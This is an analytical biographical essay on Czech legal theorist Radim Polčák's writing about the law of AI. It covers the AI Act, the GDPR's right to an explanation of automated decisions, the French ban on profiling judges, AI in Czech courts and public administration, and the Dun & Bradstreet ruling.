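# Radim Polčák on the legal regulation of AI and autonomous systems

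## Polčák's career, institutions and advisory work

Radim Polčák (born 1978) is a Czech legal scholar who writes about how law can govern information technology, including machines that learn from data and act without a person directing them. He is a professor at the Institute of Law and Technology in Masaryk University's law faculty in Brno, and the university's vice-rector for development, legal affairs and information technologies. He ran the institute for years. Matěj Myška, an intellectual property lawyer, has headed it since 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *O autorovi / autorech*, the "about the authors" pages of a textbook both men helped write. Some biographies in English, including *Radim Polcak* on the website of ECTA, a European trade mark association, still call Polčák the institute's head.

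Polčák's formal field is legal theory, which is a good reason to read him on AI. Specialists in copyright or product safety usually ask what the rules of their branch require of a new machine, while legal theorists ask more basic questions about what a rule is, whom it can bind, and how anyone can tell whether an official has followed it. Machine learning raises problems at this level. If a program rejects a loan application and nobody, including its programmer, can explain why, can the applicant contest the decision, and what would a court examine? Versions of this problem arise in data protection, liability and court procedure, and Polčák has written on all three. He published much of this work before the EU passed its general law on AI in 2024, so readers have to check the older arguments against that statute.

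Polčák received his law degree in 2002 and his doctorate, in commercial law, in 2005, according to the CV on his Masaryk University staff page, *prof. JUDr. Radim Polčák, Ph.D*. After graduating, he worked for five months as a lawyer for the South Moravian regional authority, then in March 2003 joined Masaryk, where he has remained. He completed his habilitation, the Central European qualification for senior academic posts, in 2012 and became a full professor in 2022, both in the theory of law. In a 2020 interview with epravo.cz, *10 otázek pro … Radima Polčáka*, he said his greatest success at work was when his old supervisor, Professor Hajn, came up to him after a talk in Karlovy Vary and said he had liked it.

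The publications listed in Masaryk University's *Curriculum vitae* (2019) show how Polčák's subject changed. Around 2007 and 2008 he was publishing on spam, the liability of internet providers and unfair competition online. Over the next few years he published "Information Theory of Law", "Law and the Nature of Information" and "Coding of Law", followed in 2012 by a 388-page book, *Internet a proměny práva* ("Internet and metamorphoses of law"). Jan Hurdík's review, *Polčák R. Internet a proměny práva* (2013), credited the book with filling a gap in Czech writing on technology law that had existed since Viktor Knapp, the jurist who brought cybernetics into Czech legal thought. Hurdík had a prior professional connection to Polčák, having published a book with him in 2009. Polčák published *Information Sovereignty*, written with Dan Svantesson, on state power and data privacy in 2017, and an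 article on liability for AI in 2018.

### The institute, the conference and the journals

Polčák founded the institute, which offers beer law among its subjects, according to his author page on Fifteen Eighty Four, Cambridge University Press's blog. He heads Masaryk's doctoral programme in the law of information and communication technologies. Since 2010 he has also led the institute's observer delegations to UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model rules for international trade, where observers can speak but the member states decide. His research grants include European projects on surveillance and privacy. He was also principal investigator on a Czech project analysing citations in case law, which is closer to data science than to most legal scholarship.

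Polčák has chaired the Cyberspace conference in Brno since 2003. His speaker biography for ITAPA, a Slovak technology congress, describes it as an annual international symposium. He was also general chair of a national counterpart, České právo a informační technologie ("Czech law and information technologies"), from 2009 to 2017. Myška is now that conference's main organiser.

Polčák also founded two journals. The *Masaryk University Journal of Law and Technology* publishes in English for an international readership. He became its editor-in-chief in 2007, and his colleague Jakub Harašta has edited it since 2018. *Revue pro právo a technologie* ("Law and Technology Review") is for Czech readers and comes out twice a year. Only its "discussion" and "topic" sections are peer-reviewed, according to its imprint (*Revue pro právo a technologie*, 2024). František Kasl now edits it, and Polčák is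 honorary chair of the editorial board.

These ties matter when assessing Polčák's work on algorithms, because two of the main articles appeared in the two journals in 2019. The English article, on transparency in what he calls the algorithmic processing of rights (automated systems deciding matters that affect people's legal rights), appeared in the *Masaryk University Journal*. The Czech article, on the legitimacy of processing case law automatically, appeared in the *Revue*. Publishing in journals with such ties is common enough in a small field. Harašta had already taken over the English journal, but works at the same institute, so the article did not need approval from an outside editor.

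### The textbook, and who wrote its chapter on AI

*Právo informačních technologií* ("Information Technology Law"), by Polčák, Myška and colleagues (2018), is a general textbook with eleven authors. It opens with a chapter on method, then covers the law's reach on the internet, the liability of online services, data, software, electronic documents, domain names, privacy, telecommunications, and finally cybersecurity and cybercrime. It has no separate chapter on AI.

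The second edition of the textbook, *Právo informačních technologií, 2. vydání* (Polčák, Loutocký and colleagues, 2024), is a complete rewrite and adds a chapter on AI. Wolters Kluwer released it on 6 December 2024. It now has fourteen authors and its title names no editor, so "Polčák's textbook" is a loose description even though his name comes first. Polčák and colleagues arrange the material by practical problem instead of by branch of law because, they argue, practising lawyers cannot specialise the way professors do. The book states the law as of 31 December 2023, but part of the AI chapter must be later, since it uses the final text of an EU regulation adopted in June 2024.

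That chapter, *Umělá inteligence* ("Artificial Intelligence"), has no byline. Two details hint that Polčák wrote it or helped write it. Its main example comes from an article he published in 2024, and its first footnote credits a research project, the Central European Digital Media Observatory, whose legal team he leads. Neither is proof, because a co-author could have borrowed the example and worked on the same project. Unless a signed version turns up, the chapter's opinions can only be attributed to the book and its authors as a group.

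His lectures need similar care. Masaryk University's list of his output, which had 292 items in 2024, includes "A Lawyer Under Pressure by AI", "Certification of AI-Based Systems under the New EU AI Regulatory Framework" and "Predictive and Generative Technologies in the Judiciary". It records the last as a conference paper without proceedings and gives no journal or book for the other two. The second title shows that he spoke about certification, but not whether he thinks it works. The 2024 article behind the textbook's example, "Umělá inteligence v justici" ("Artificial intelligence in the judiciary"), appeared in *Soudce*, a magazine for judges, so readers can cite what it says as his view.

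### Advisory posts

From October 2017 to March 2018 Polčák was a special adviser to the European Commission on robotics and data protection policy. In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission for civil-law rules on robotics, mainly on liability for harm. The Commission replied in April 2018, a month after Polčák's term ended, with a strategy called *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* and a staff paper on liability. His CVs give only the title, subject and dates of his post, not what he recommended or whether anyone acted on it. The textbook's AI chapter discusses both Commission documents at some length but does not mention an adviser.

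Three more posts date from 2022, and Masaryk University's *Curriculum Vitae*, which dates from 2023, lists all of them as current. One has since lapsed. Polčák belonged to the Digital Team, an advisory board to the Deputy Prime Minister responsible for digitisation, only until 2024. The other two still stood under "present" in the university's CV in August 2026:

- Czech national expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that has since joined forces with the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. The newer CV accordingly adds "later AI.OECD".
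- Member of the Legislative Council, the government's advisory body on draft legislation. Legislativní rada vlády's *Výroční zpráva o činnosti Legislativní rady vlády za rok 2025*, the council's annual report, names the justice minister, Jeroným Tejc, as its chair. Polčák had earlier sat on one of the council's committees for administrative law.

The biography in the 2024 textbook also lists his seat on the Legislative Council. The only evidence for 2026 is the university's CV, and such lists can be out of date.

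In 2023 Polčák joined the appeals committee of NÚKIB, the Czech national cybersecurity agency, and in 2024 he joined a panel advising the head of the Czech telecommunications regulator on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Since 2023 he has also been a voting member of noyb, the Vienna-based group that brings privacy complaints against large companies. He therefore advises regulators while belonging to an organisation that presses regulators to be stricter, which is relevant context for his writing on enforcement.

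There is no documentation of how much, if at all, this work has changed AI policy. Good evidence would be a draft provision traceable to Polčák, a published opinion, or minutes in which officials adopt his proposal, but the CVs list none of these. His seat on the Legislative Council means that he can comment on bills, but it does not show what he said about any particular one.

The record is a little fuller for cybersecurity. Polčák carried out commissioned studies for the National Security Authority in 2016, on bringing Czech law into line with the EU's first cybersecurity directive, and for Military Intelligence in 2016 and 2018, on cyber defence. The cybersecurity agency NÚKIB gave him an honorary award in 2022. But the CVs name only the client and topic of each study, so they don't show which provisions of Czech law, if any, came from his work.

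### Autonomous systems, the GDPR and the AI Act

An autonomous system is a machine or program whose makers did not fully fix its behaviour, typically because it learned from data. *Umělá inteligence* contrasts building one with writing ordinary software, where a programmer writes the steps the machine will follow. For an autonomous system, the programmer writes a program that learns, and specifies what it should learn and from what material. This program then processes the data and produces its own operating code, which consists of a huge number of numerical settings. An engineer can watch those settings at work, as a scientist can watch neurons fire, but may still be unable to say what procedure led from a given input to its output.

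The law already has rules for harm caused by things that move on their own, such as animals and machines. According to the chapter, these are an imperfect comparison for a robot lawnmower. People get a dog for company and a car to drive, but they buy a robot lawnmower so that it will work while they do something else. That independence also makes it hard to say who was at fault when the lawnmower causes harm.

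The chapter's example, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, comes from Polčák's article. Tay's task was to write posts that people would like, and it learned from the most popular posts on the network and from reactions to its own. It was soon producing hateful messages in bulk. Microsoft withdrew it, tried to repair it and released it again, but it behaved even worse and Microsoft switched it off for good. According to the chapter, Tay would have come across as a distinguished philologist if Twitter's users had preferred elegant prose about Greek philosophy, and nothing the programmer did would account for the difference.

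That goes too far. Somebody at Microsoft chose popularity as the goal and Twitter as the place to learn, and a court looking for negligence could start with those two decisions. It is true, though, that nobody wrote the hateful behaviour into the program, and inspecting the program beforehand would not have revealed it. Any legal rule that requires someone to prove how a system works, or requires the organisation using it to explain this to outsiders, will run into the same difficulty.

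One such rule is in the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. It governs how information about identifiable people is handled and gives those people rights against whoever holds it, including some right to learn the logic behind automated decisions about them. In Oxford University Press's 2020 commentary on the regulation, Polčák wrote the chapter on the transparent information provision, which covers how organisations communicate with people who use their rights.

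The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, that "may" adapt after deployment, and that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because of the word "may", a system that stopped learning before it went on sale can still fall under the Act. The textbook chapter describes the definition as hard to understand and notes, with some amusement, that years of negotiation produced something close to the description of a "robot" in the Parliament's 2017 resolution, but without the physical body.

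The Act's requirements depend mostly on risk. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. Systems that pose a high risk to people's rights, such as the rights to property, privacy, a fair trial or life, must meet strict conditions in advance. Most other systems carry light duties or none. General-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, have their own rules, with additional ones for models that pose a systemic risk. Some transparency duties apply at any level of risk, for instance to systems that talk with people or generate deepfakes.

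Lawyers had argued beforehand about whether to regulate machine learning as such or only its dangerous uses, since the technology, unlike nuclear power, is not hazardous in itself. The chapter describes a panel of five international experts who reviewed the Commission's first draft as part of a Czech research project. The organisers expected scope to be a main point of contention, but only one of the five objected to the draft's broad scope. The others accepted it chiefly because the requirements for low-risk systems were so light that practically anyone could meet them.

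## Law as an information system, and AI in courts and public offices

Polčák's writing on AI in the courts rests on his theory that law is an information system whose purpose is to inform society. By "inform" he means something closer to "put in order" than to "tell". He held this theory before the GDPR or the AI Act existed. The first chapter of *Právo a evropská informační společnost* ("Law and the European information society"; Polčák, 2009) opens with information and entropy. *Pět tichých minut za Viktorem Knappem* ("Five quiet minutes for Viktor Knapp"; Polčák, 2013) traces the idea to Knapp's work. *Legitimita automatizovaného zpracování judikatury* ("The legitimacy of automated processing of case law"; Polčák, 2019) is the article that applies it most directly to machines.

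### Information against entropy

The theory comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Physical systems left to themselves tend towards disorder, or entropy, while living things stay organised for as long as they live. Wiener wanted to describe how living things do this and to imitate it. He used the word "information" for what keeps them organised, and treated it as the direct opposite of entropy.

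Knapp and the other founders of legal informatics (the study of law as information and of the tools that process it) applied the idea to society. A society can also be more or less organised, and law helps to organise it. On this view, a legal text is information only if it helps to organise society. Otherwise it is just data, and Polčák holds that people cannot tell which it is by looking at it.

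A better legal database helps more people find the rules that apply to them, but this makes society more orderly only if the rules are good. A statute can be valid and still bad, and distributing it efficiently spreads disorder. Taken literally, the theory would require the database to publicise good laws and hide bad ones. Polčák calls this absurd and illegitimate, since nobody can measure the informational quality of a law before people have applied it. Legal informatics therefore settled for a problem it could solve, processing legal data efficiently whatever its quality. He thinks much of information technology has done the same, leaving people with excellent tools and no clear idea what they are for.

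In *Informace a data v právu* ("Information and data in law"), Polčák argues that a rule cannot organise anyone if it presupposes facts that do not exist or imposes duties that make no sense in reality. He finds some of the most glaring examples of such rules in the law on information itself.

Physicists and communications engineers can calculate entropy, but Polčák offers no way of calculating it for a society, so lawyers can use the theory to ask a question but not to measure the answer. The theory also has trouble explaining what is wrong with a well-run tyranny, which may be extremely orderly. Later in the 2019 article he treats justice as a separate purpose of law, which helps, but he takes it from legal philosophy rather than from Wiener.

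### Why the text of the law is not enough

*The Law and the Art of Complexity*, Polčák's introduction to the 2006 Cyberspace conference, explains why he doubts that law can be reduced to its texts. It describes a view he calls legislative optimism, in which the lawmaker decides what the law should be and puts it into words, and readers recover the lawmaker's will from those words. He sees two obstacles to this. Language is too imprecise, as the philosopher Leibniz found when he failed to devise a language that could describe every fact exactly. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every case, so readers often have to guess what they would have wanted.

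Polčák preferred a rival view, that lawmakers discover law and put it into words rather than create it. As evidence he cited early computer networks, where he remembered people being very courteous although no legislator or administrator made them. This picture is rosy, since the users were small groups of enthusiasts and bulletin board operators could throw people out. He admitted that this view of law leaves lawyers arguing from vague notions such as reason and fairness, but he thought it explained why experienced lawyers handle hard questions better than novices who know the same statutes. He compared law to an anthill, whose logistics nobody could predict by studying individual ants.

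In the conference essay, "code" means statutes. *Code and Complexity* (Polčák, 2007) is about software code. It is a three-page reply to Lawrence Lessig, the American law professor known for arguing that software regulates behaviour online much as law does. Lessig thought people had to build basic human values into cyberspace deliberately and in advance, and Polčák offered an alternative. The conference essay suggests a likely reason for his disagreement. If legislators cannot put the whole of the law into words, programmers are unlikely to be able to put it into software, and some order may arise without their help.

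Polčák returned to the difficulty of formalising thought in an essay on coding human reason and morality. A computer starts out knowing nothing, so programmers must spell out everything down to the binary level, and he thought this experience had finally made people feel how hard the task is. Polčák (2012), in *Internet a proměny práva*, discussed the thesis that the foundations of law stay stable when they become virtual. The 2019 article cites that book for two of its premises: that people cannot recognise information by inspection and that good distribution makes a bad law worse.

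### What gives a court decision its quality

A statute is either valid or not, but in Czech law earlier court decisions bind by degrees. A judge follows them when the need for equal treatment or legal certainty is strong enough. Some of the factors involved can be counted, and Polčák thinks computers can be useful here. They can estimate how much a judgment matters in practice, though not whether it is good. American lawyers have used Shepard's citation index to make such estimates for over a century.

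A judgment settles the rights of the parties and may later guide other people. The parties are mainly concerned with its inner form, meaning the ruling and the reasons. Its outer form matters more to everyone else. This is what the judgment's context adds to it, such as the court's rank, citations by later courts, a place in an official collection, scholarly comment and index terms. It also includes the headnote, a sentence stating the legal point, which Czech lawyers treat as almost sacred. Polčák points out that an editor with no official authority may have written the headnote, and that one judgment can have several.

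The outer form can add informational quality or take it away. A faulty judgment brings disorder into the parties' affairs, but a commentator who identifies the fault and explains the remedy can make it useful to other people. Careless statistics have the opposite effect. According to Polčák, Czech courts impose much harsher sentences before lunch than after it because they usually hear defendants held in custody in the morning, and these tend to face more serious charges. The reason is not hunger. He cites no study for the pattern, but the example still shows how a journalist could mislead readers with accurate numbers by not mentioning the custody cases.

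Polčák is impatient with judges who worry about how their sentences will read as headnotes, or who want to leave a mark on the law. A continental court has authority to decide the dispute before it, but not to make law. If a judge let a ruling depend on its expected use in later cases, the parties could fairly object that she was not deciding their rights at all.

### The French ban on profiling judges

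Analytical software exposes judges to a similar temptation. Given enough of a judge's judgments, a program can chart how her opinions have changed, which literature she draws on and how she reacts when a higher court overturns her. Judges regard consistency as a virtue, and few would enjoy seeing a record of their inconsistencies, even minor ones.

According to Polčák, France was the first democracy to legislate against this. Article 33 of its justice reform act of 23 March 2019 prohibits anyone from processing the personal data of judges or court officials to compare or predict their real or supposed official conduct. Offenders face criminal penalties. As Polčák translates it, the ban would not seem to cover a program that forecasts the outcome of a lawsuit from the facts and the applicable law, without using data about the judge. He omits this limit when he later writes that France banned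 the processing of judicial data and the publication of predictions.

His defence of the ban starts with the vague terms in statutes. Legislators who want a term to keep one meaning can define it. When they leave it open, they oblige judges to keep reconsidering what it means as society changes and the judges gain experience. A judge who changes her mind about such a term over twenty years may be doing exactly what the legislature asked. Predictive software makes this harder, because the losing party can point to a forecast and demand to know why she departed from it. Better software makes that question harder to answer. She may start to suppress her intuition without being ordered to and without noticing.

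The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch held that law has three purposes: certainty, justice and practical usefulness. Polčák argues that profiling favours certainty at the expense of the other two, which he considers at least debatable. From his cybernetic theory of information, he also concludes that suppressing a judge's intuition is plainly wrong, because living things respond to change by producing new information and a judge who merely extrapolates from past rulings produces none. Without that theory, only his weaker claim about the balance between law's purposes remains.

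He also compares judges with doctors. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program has to justify this to the patient and bear the responsibility, so she may stop disagreeing and only check the program's answer for glaring errors. Polčák also predicted that no program would ever match a top human diagnostician, which now looks wrong. If the program is the better diagnostician, deferring to it is good for patients. His argument is stronger for judges. A diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of what earlier doctors thought, but a program trained on past judgments predicts what judges will do, and even a perfect prediction would not show that they ought to do it.

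Critics in Europe and the United States objected that the ban was a wholly disproportionate restriction on freedom of expression and the right to obtain and process information about public authorities. Polčák cites a post by Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, "France Criminalises Research on Judges". Open justice allows the public to check on judges, and some faults are visible only across many judgments. For example, a thousand judgments might show that a judge is consistently harsher on foreigners than her colleagues are, while one harsh sentence for a foreigner proves little.

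Polčák has no good answer to this. He accepts that statistics can expose inefficient procedures and suspicious anomalies, but he doesn't explain how outsiders could find an anomaly in one judge's record once comparing judges is a crime. A judge with sound intuition and a prejudiced judge can look the same in the data, since both depart from the usual pattern, and the ban protects both equally.

His own history of the subject also supports the critics to some extent. In 1963 Knapp wrote that automated checks on court statistics could serve the important political goal of supervising respect for "socialist legality". He gradually dropped the idea, but in 1985 an official of the Slovak justice ministry was still describing a computer system that would help the ministry manage the courts. Under communism the danger came from a government that controlled the courts and the data, and letting the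 public analyse judges as well would not obviously have made things worse.

Polčák cautiously concludes that the ban is not obviously excessive and may be legitimate. He likens the method to prohibition and admits that nobody yet knows how serious the threat to independence is. As an alternative, he mentions that lawyers could tolerate some unexplained inconsistency in rulings or in the reasons for them. This seems a weak basis for a criminal offence, and the article contains no evidence that profiling had changed how any judge decided a case.

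### Text generators, legal databases and evidence

By 2024 Polčák was writing about generative tools for the people likely to use them. In *Umělá inteligence v justici*, Polčák (2024) compared their spread to that of internet services in the 1990s, in that people know the technology and have some experience of it but cannot predict which uses will last. He told his readers, many of them judges, not to dismiss the subject as futurology that would matter only after they had retired. Courts were already dealing with deepfakes and disputes over authorship.

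Polčák (2024), in *Umělá inteligence ve správní praxi* ("Artificial intelligence in administrative practice"), is about public offices and is more enthusiastic. He sets aside "romanticizing or even esoteric visions" of AI and looks at tools that are on the market and that people have tested in practice. He discusses three:

- Text generators, which can draft documents such as letters and decisions.
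- Generative legal information systems, which can answer a legal question in prose where an older database would return a list of documents.
- Predictive systems for evidence, which could, for instance, estimate how likely it is that a document is genuine.

Polčák evidently accepts all three as possible aids to administrative procedure and expects them to make it more efficient. In the abstract, he attaches no conditions to any of them and does not say whether a machine may ever make the decision itself. He also sees legal risks, since he gave a lecture that year called *Právní rizika použití AI při rozhodování ve správním řízení v 1. stupni* ("Legal risks of using AI in first-instance administrative decisions"), but the title does not identify them.

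Polčák's 2019 distinctions suggest where some of the risks lie. A generative legal database adds to a judgment's outer form, because its summary works like a headnote, but there is no editor to ask about it. A text generator also supplies part of the inner form, the reasons. Olga Pouperová, an administrative lawyer at Palacký University in Olomouc, observes in *Využití systémů umělé inteligence při výkonu působnosti v oblasti veřejné správy* ("The use of AI systems in the exercise of public administration", 2026) that officials sometimes discover while writing the reasons that the decision cannot stand. An official who receives finished reasons from a machine may never discover this. She therefore thinks it too simple to ask only who signed the decision, as a Canadian court did when a man who had been refused a work permit complained about the use of AI.

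Pouperová also describes limits that Polčák's abstract does not mention. The Czech Code of Administrative Procedure assumes that human officials exercise an office's powers, so a machine cannot replace them without new legislation. A draft amendment would allow automated proceedings but exclude appeals. She would also keep autonomous decisions out of independent regulators, offices whose members must have particular personal qualities, and boards that decide by vote. She thinks AI would be easiest to use for first-instance decisions that grant every party's request in full, because the Code does not require reasons for them.

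Pouperová and Polčák both distrust uniformity for its own sake. The explanatory report on the amendment presents consistent decisions as an advantage of automation, and Czech officials have a duty to treat like cases alike. Pouperová replies that somebody must first judge whether the cases are alike, and that a system trained on prejudiced material will be consistently prejudiced.

At least one Czech court has ruled on the use of a generative tool's output as evidence. In 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague held that an answer from ChatGPT could not help to establish the facts. A party would have to check the answer against other sources, and those sources would then be the evidence. Pomahač (2026), in *Umělá inteligence a soudní přezkum* ("Artificial intelligence and judicial review"), finds this out of touch, since human statements need checking too. The ruling concerned a general chatbot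 and does not settle how a court should treat a specialised system, such as one that detects forgeries.

Pomahač, who teaches at Charles University in Prague, also reports research relevant to Polčák's fears about judges. In Shenzhen, judges tell an AI system how they have decided each disputed issue, and it drafts the reasons for them to edit. A survey-based study of these judges found that they tended to adopt its suggestions without much thought when their workload was heavy. Polčák described the same mechanism in his example of the doctor, although the Shenzhen system drafts judgments and does not profile anyone. A Chicago study found that language models apply the law more formalistically than experienced judges, who are strongly influenced by non-legal factors. Polčák would call some of those factors intuition. Pomahač reports that judicial discretion mixes professional experience with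 bias, so we cannot tell from this finding whether a more consistent judge would lose the experience or the bias.

Pomahač thinks it would be highly imprudent to make administrative judges dependent on AI, but he would rather have courts adapt their own methods than have limits imposed from outside. The French ban is an outside limit. The AI Act relies on human oversight, and Úlehlová (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Civil Judicial Proceedings*, reads it as ruling out high-risk systems that decide people's rights with no possibility of human intervention. The overseer must be able to disregard or override the output. In Polčák's example, a doctor can also do this but defers to the program because disagreeing is too much trouble.

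Czech law has no specific rules on AI in the courts, according to Úlehlová, but some people there already use it. A presentation on current practice by Malý (2025), *Umělá inteligence v českém soudnictví* ("Artificial intelligence in the Czech judiciary"), describes people ranging from sceptics to very active pioneers, some of whom use "unofficial" tools.

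## State control of technology and the review of algorithms

Courts and public offices can decide which programs their own staff may use. States have far less control over technology that private companies run, often from abroad, which is the subject of *Information Sovereignty* (Polčák and Svantesson, 2017). The book starts by comparing sovereignty with privacy. Data are part of a person's identity, and Polčák and Svantesson hold that they are part of a state's identity too, so both need control over their data to remain sovereign. Information sovereignty is therefore to a state roughly what information privacy is to a person, and one chapter in turn treats privacy as "private information sovereignty".

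International law ties a state's powers mainly to its territory. Keele (2018), in a review of *Information Sovereignty*, uses a theft of customer data from a bank to illustrate the problem. The data centre is in Britain, the hackers are in China and work through computers in Thailand, and the defrauded customers live in the United States, France, Japan and Brazil. Polčák and Svantesson treat information as a process that can go on in several states at once, rather than an object located in one. They would let a state act if it has a substantial connection to the matter and a legitimate interest in it, and if acting is reasonable given other interests. They also add a power to investigate, alongside the usual powers to make law, judge and enforce. The United States and China might then both collect evidence about the theft, even though the data centre is in Britain.

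Several states can pass this test and still make incompatible demands. The answer is again to balance interests, but each state would presumably do the balancing itself.

Jurisdiction also gives a state only the right to investigate, and its officials may still find nothing. The book's second chapter, "Potemkin's laws", is named after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Polčák (2019), in *Procedural and Institutional Backing of Transparency in Algorithmic Processing of Rights*, cited the chapter's opening page for the claim that the state cannot rely purely on its own enforcement where technology matters a great deal, because this is neither economically efficient nor technically possible. The article applies that claim to algorithms.

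### Rights that exist only on paper

Polčák wrote the article as a short comment to accompany a research proposal, and he aims to identify problems rather than solve them. He begins with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out principles that a legal system has to satisfy. The last is congruence, which requires officials' actions to match the declared rules. Polčák takes this to mean that a right nobody has the means to enforce has no value and is "virtual" rather than actual.

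Sometimes the law lacks a procedure needed to enforce it. Cyberstalking, for example, is almost impossible to prove without traffic data, the technical records of what the perpetrator did online. If a state banned cyberstalking but gave the police no access to these records, cases would never reach a court. Legislators could fix this by passing a procedural rule that grants access.

The procedure existed in the Google Street View case. The FCC, the American communications regulator, investigated an allegation that Google's camera cars had been collecting the content of wireless networks they drove past, including highly sensitive personal data. The FCC could prove this for unsecured networks but had no evidence for secured ones, so it asked Google for a copy of the data. Google replied that no authority needed to examine Americans' communications to resolve the matter, and the FCC never got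 the data. Google paid a $25,000 fine for obstructing the investigation.

Polčák doubts that more pressure would have helped. Google could have handed over all the raw data and said it had no means or motive to interpret them, which would have left the FCC with a vast amount of binary data. Or Google could have said it had deleted the data, and the FCC would have had to believe this or somehow disprove it. He thinks legislators cannot fix this kind of obstacle.

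The actual events are weaker evidence than Polčák suggests. Google refused, and a $25,000 fine was too small to make a company of its size reconsider, so the obvious remedy to try first is a much larger fine. Technical complexity defeats the regulator only in his two hypothetical scenarios, and in one of them a regulator with its own engineers might have managed quite well.

### The refused loan applicant

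Polčák distinguishes two ways of checking a program that decides about people's rights. Transparency rules are meant to let someone review the algorithm in general (*in abstracto*) for compliance with the law. A right to human review lets a person reassess one particular decision (*in concreto*). An official who overturns a program's decision to refuse a woman helps her, but learns little about whether the program refuses too many women. The article is mainly about general review.

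Polčák considers the GDPR's right to know the logic of automated decisions a general principle that nobody can turn directly into a specific claim, although it looks like a tool for reviewing algorithms. In his example, an algorithm rejects a loan application and the applicant asks for the logic. If a court ruled that she was entitled to information on the logic of processing, nobody, including the lender, could say what the lender had to do to comply. He discusses three things she might receive.

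The lender could tell her in general terms which factors the algorithm takes into account, such as income and existing debts, but not how it uses them. Neither she nor an independent reviewer could prove, or even guess, whether the algorithm discriminates unlawfully.

She could receive the source code, though copyright and trade secrets make that unlikely. She would then have to work out for herself what it means. If the lender explained the code to her, she could never check the explanation against the code.

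A lender could also let a loan applicant test its algorithm by submitting invented applications and gradually reconstructing how it works from the results. Polčák thinks an ordinary person could learn almost nothing useful this way without "an army of boffins" and a supercomputer. He adds that even a reconstruction would give a misleading picture of an autonomous system.

Polčák's case against testing is the weakest of the three, because a tester can find discrimination without reconstructing or even being able to read the algorithm. The tester can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. Simple pairs would miss a program that picks up sex indirectly, such as from occupation, so a serious test would need realistic data on many applicants. A regulator could run such a test but few individuals could, so his objection is about who should do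 the testing.

The system's makers are another possible source of evidence. A programmer who wrote the discrimination into the code could testify to it, but Polčák thinks this is about as likely as Google incriminating itself. If the system learned to discriminate from data, even its creator may be unable to find or repair the fault, as Microsoft was with its chatbot Tay. He concludes that the law has to treat all but the simplest algorithms as black or nearly black boxes.

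### Performance-based rules and Ponder Stibbons

Polčák bases his proposal on a change he saw already under way in data protection and cybersecurity. Legislators were moving from rules that prescribe behaviour to performance-based rules, which set a result and let the regulated company decide how to achieve it. His examples are the GDPR and the EU's 2016 cybersecurity directive. The state requires companies to write the detailed rules themselves because they understand the technology.

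Polčák refers readers to Cary Coglianese's article "The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation" for an explanation of such rules, but he doesn't discuss the limits. An important one here is that somebody still has to measure the result. A rule against discrimination is little use if nobody can detect discrimination, which was the difficulty in the loan example.

Polčák models the person who might detect it on Ponder Stibbons, a character in Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novels. Stibbons created Hex, a computer powered by ants. Its calculations depend mostly on what the ants do, so it is a black box even to him. He still has the authority to declare Hex faulty and repair it, because people trust his intelligence, experience and character and believe he can sense when its results are wrong. He gives no reasons, since nobody would understand them.

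Polčák would adopt only two parts of this arrangement, because real creators may be unavailable or less capable than Stibbons, and because under the rule of law, personal qualities alone do not justify power over other people's rights. He thinks the law should involve people who understand the technology in controlling and correcting algorithms, even if they have no official standing. It should also accept that a finding of illegality will not always rest on a perfect logical analysis or come with complete reasons. He sees something similar in telecommunications, where security authorities may have well-founded concerns about equipment without being able to point to a dangerous chip or line of code. The media then tend to report these concerns as allegations without evidence.

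Polčák himself calls the second idea highly problematic. Code ultimately consists of simple logical instructions, so one could argue that a court has no excuse for not explaining exactly what is wrong and how to fix it. A decision without full reasons is also hard to review. If an authority banned a lender's software based on an expert's intuition, the lender would have little to argue against on appeal. The idea is also hard to reconcile with Fuller's principle. Polčák began by asking how anyone can tell whether algorithms follow the declared rules, and incomplete reasons would make it harder to tell whether the reviewers follow them. He leaves open how much reasoning the law should require.

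### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided a case very like the loan example. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had produced a poor automated rating. An Austrian court held that the company had broken the GDPR by not providing "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least adequately explaining why it could not. The court that had to enforce this ruling did not know what the company had to do, a problem Polčák had predicted six years before the 2025 judgment, so it asked the Court of Justice.

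Polčák had also suggested that courts could make the vague principle more specific by interpreting it, and the Court of Justice did so. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation must let the person verify that the data are accurate and that the company processed them lawfully.

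Trade secrets do not release a company from this duty. The company must give the material it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access in all cases involving trade secrets.

The Court therefore agreed with Polčák that source code is no use to an applicant, and it asked for more than a list of factors. Its comments on different data are a bigger challenge to his argument, because a company can change the income figure, run the assessment again and report the result, even if nobody can read the system.

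But this still explains only one decision. The applicant might learn that another €300 a month would have got her the loan, without learning whether the system requires a higher income from women than from men. She also has to trust the company's explanation, which was Polčák's complaint about explanations of source code. An authority or court may see more if the company invokes secrecy, but its task then is to decide what to disclose, not to audit the whole system for discrimination.

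### Explanation, certification and inspection under the AI Act

The AI Act goes further towards general review. It classes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably matter most when a human made the final decision based on a machine's score. Like the right in Dun & Bradstreet, it concerns individual decisions.

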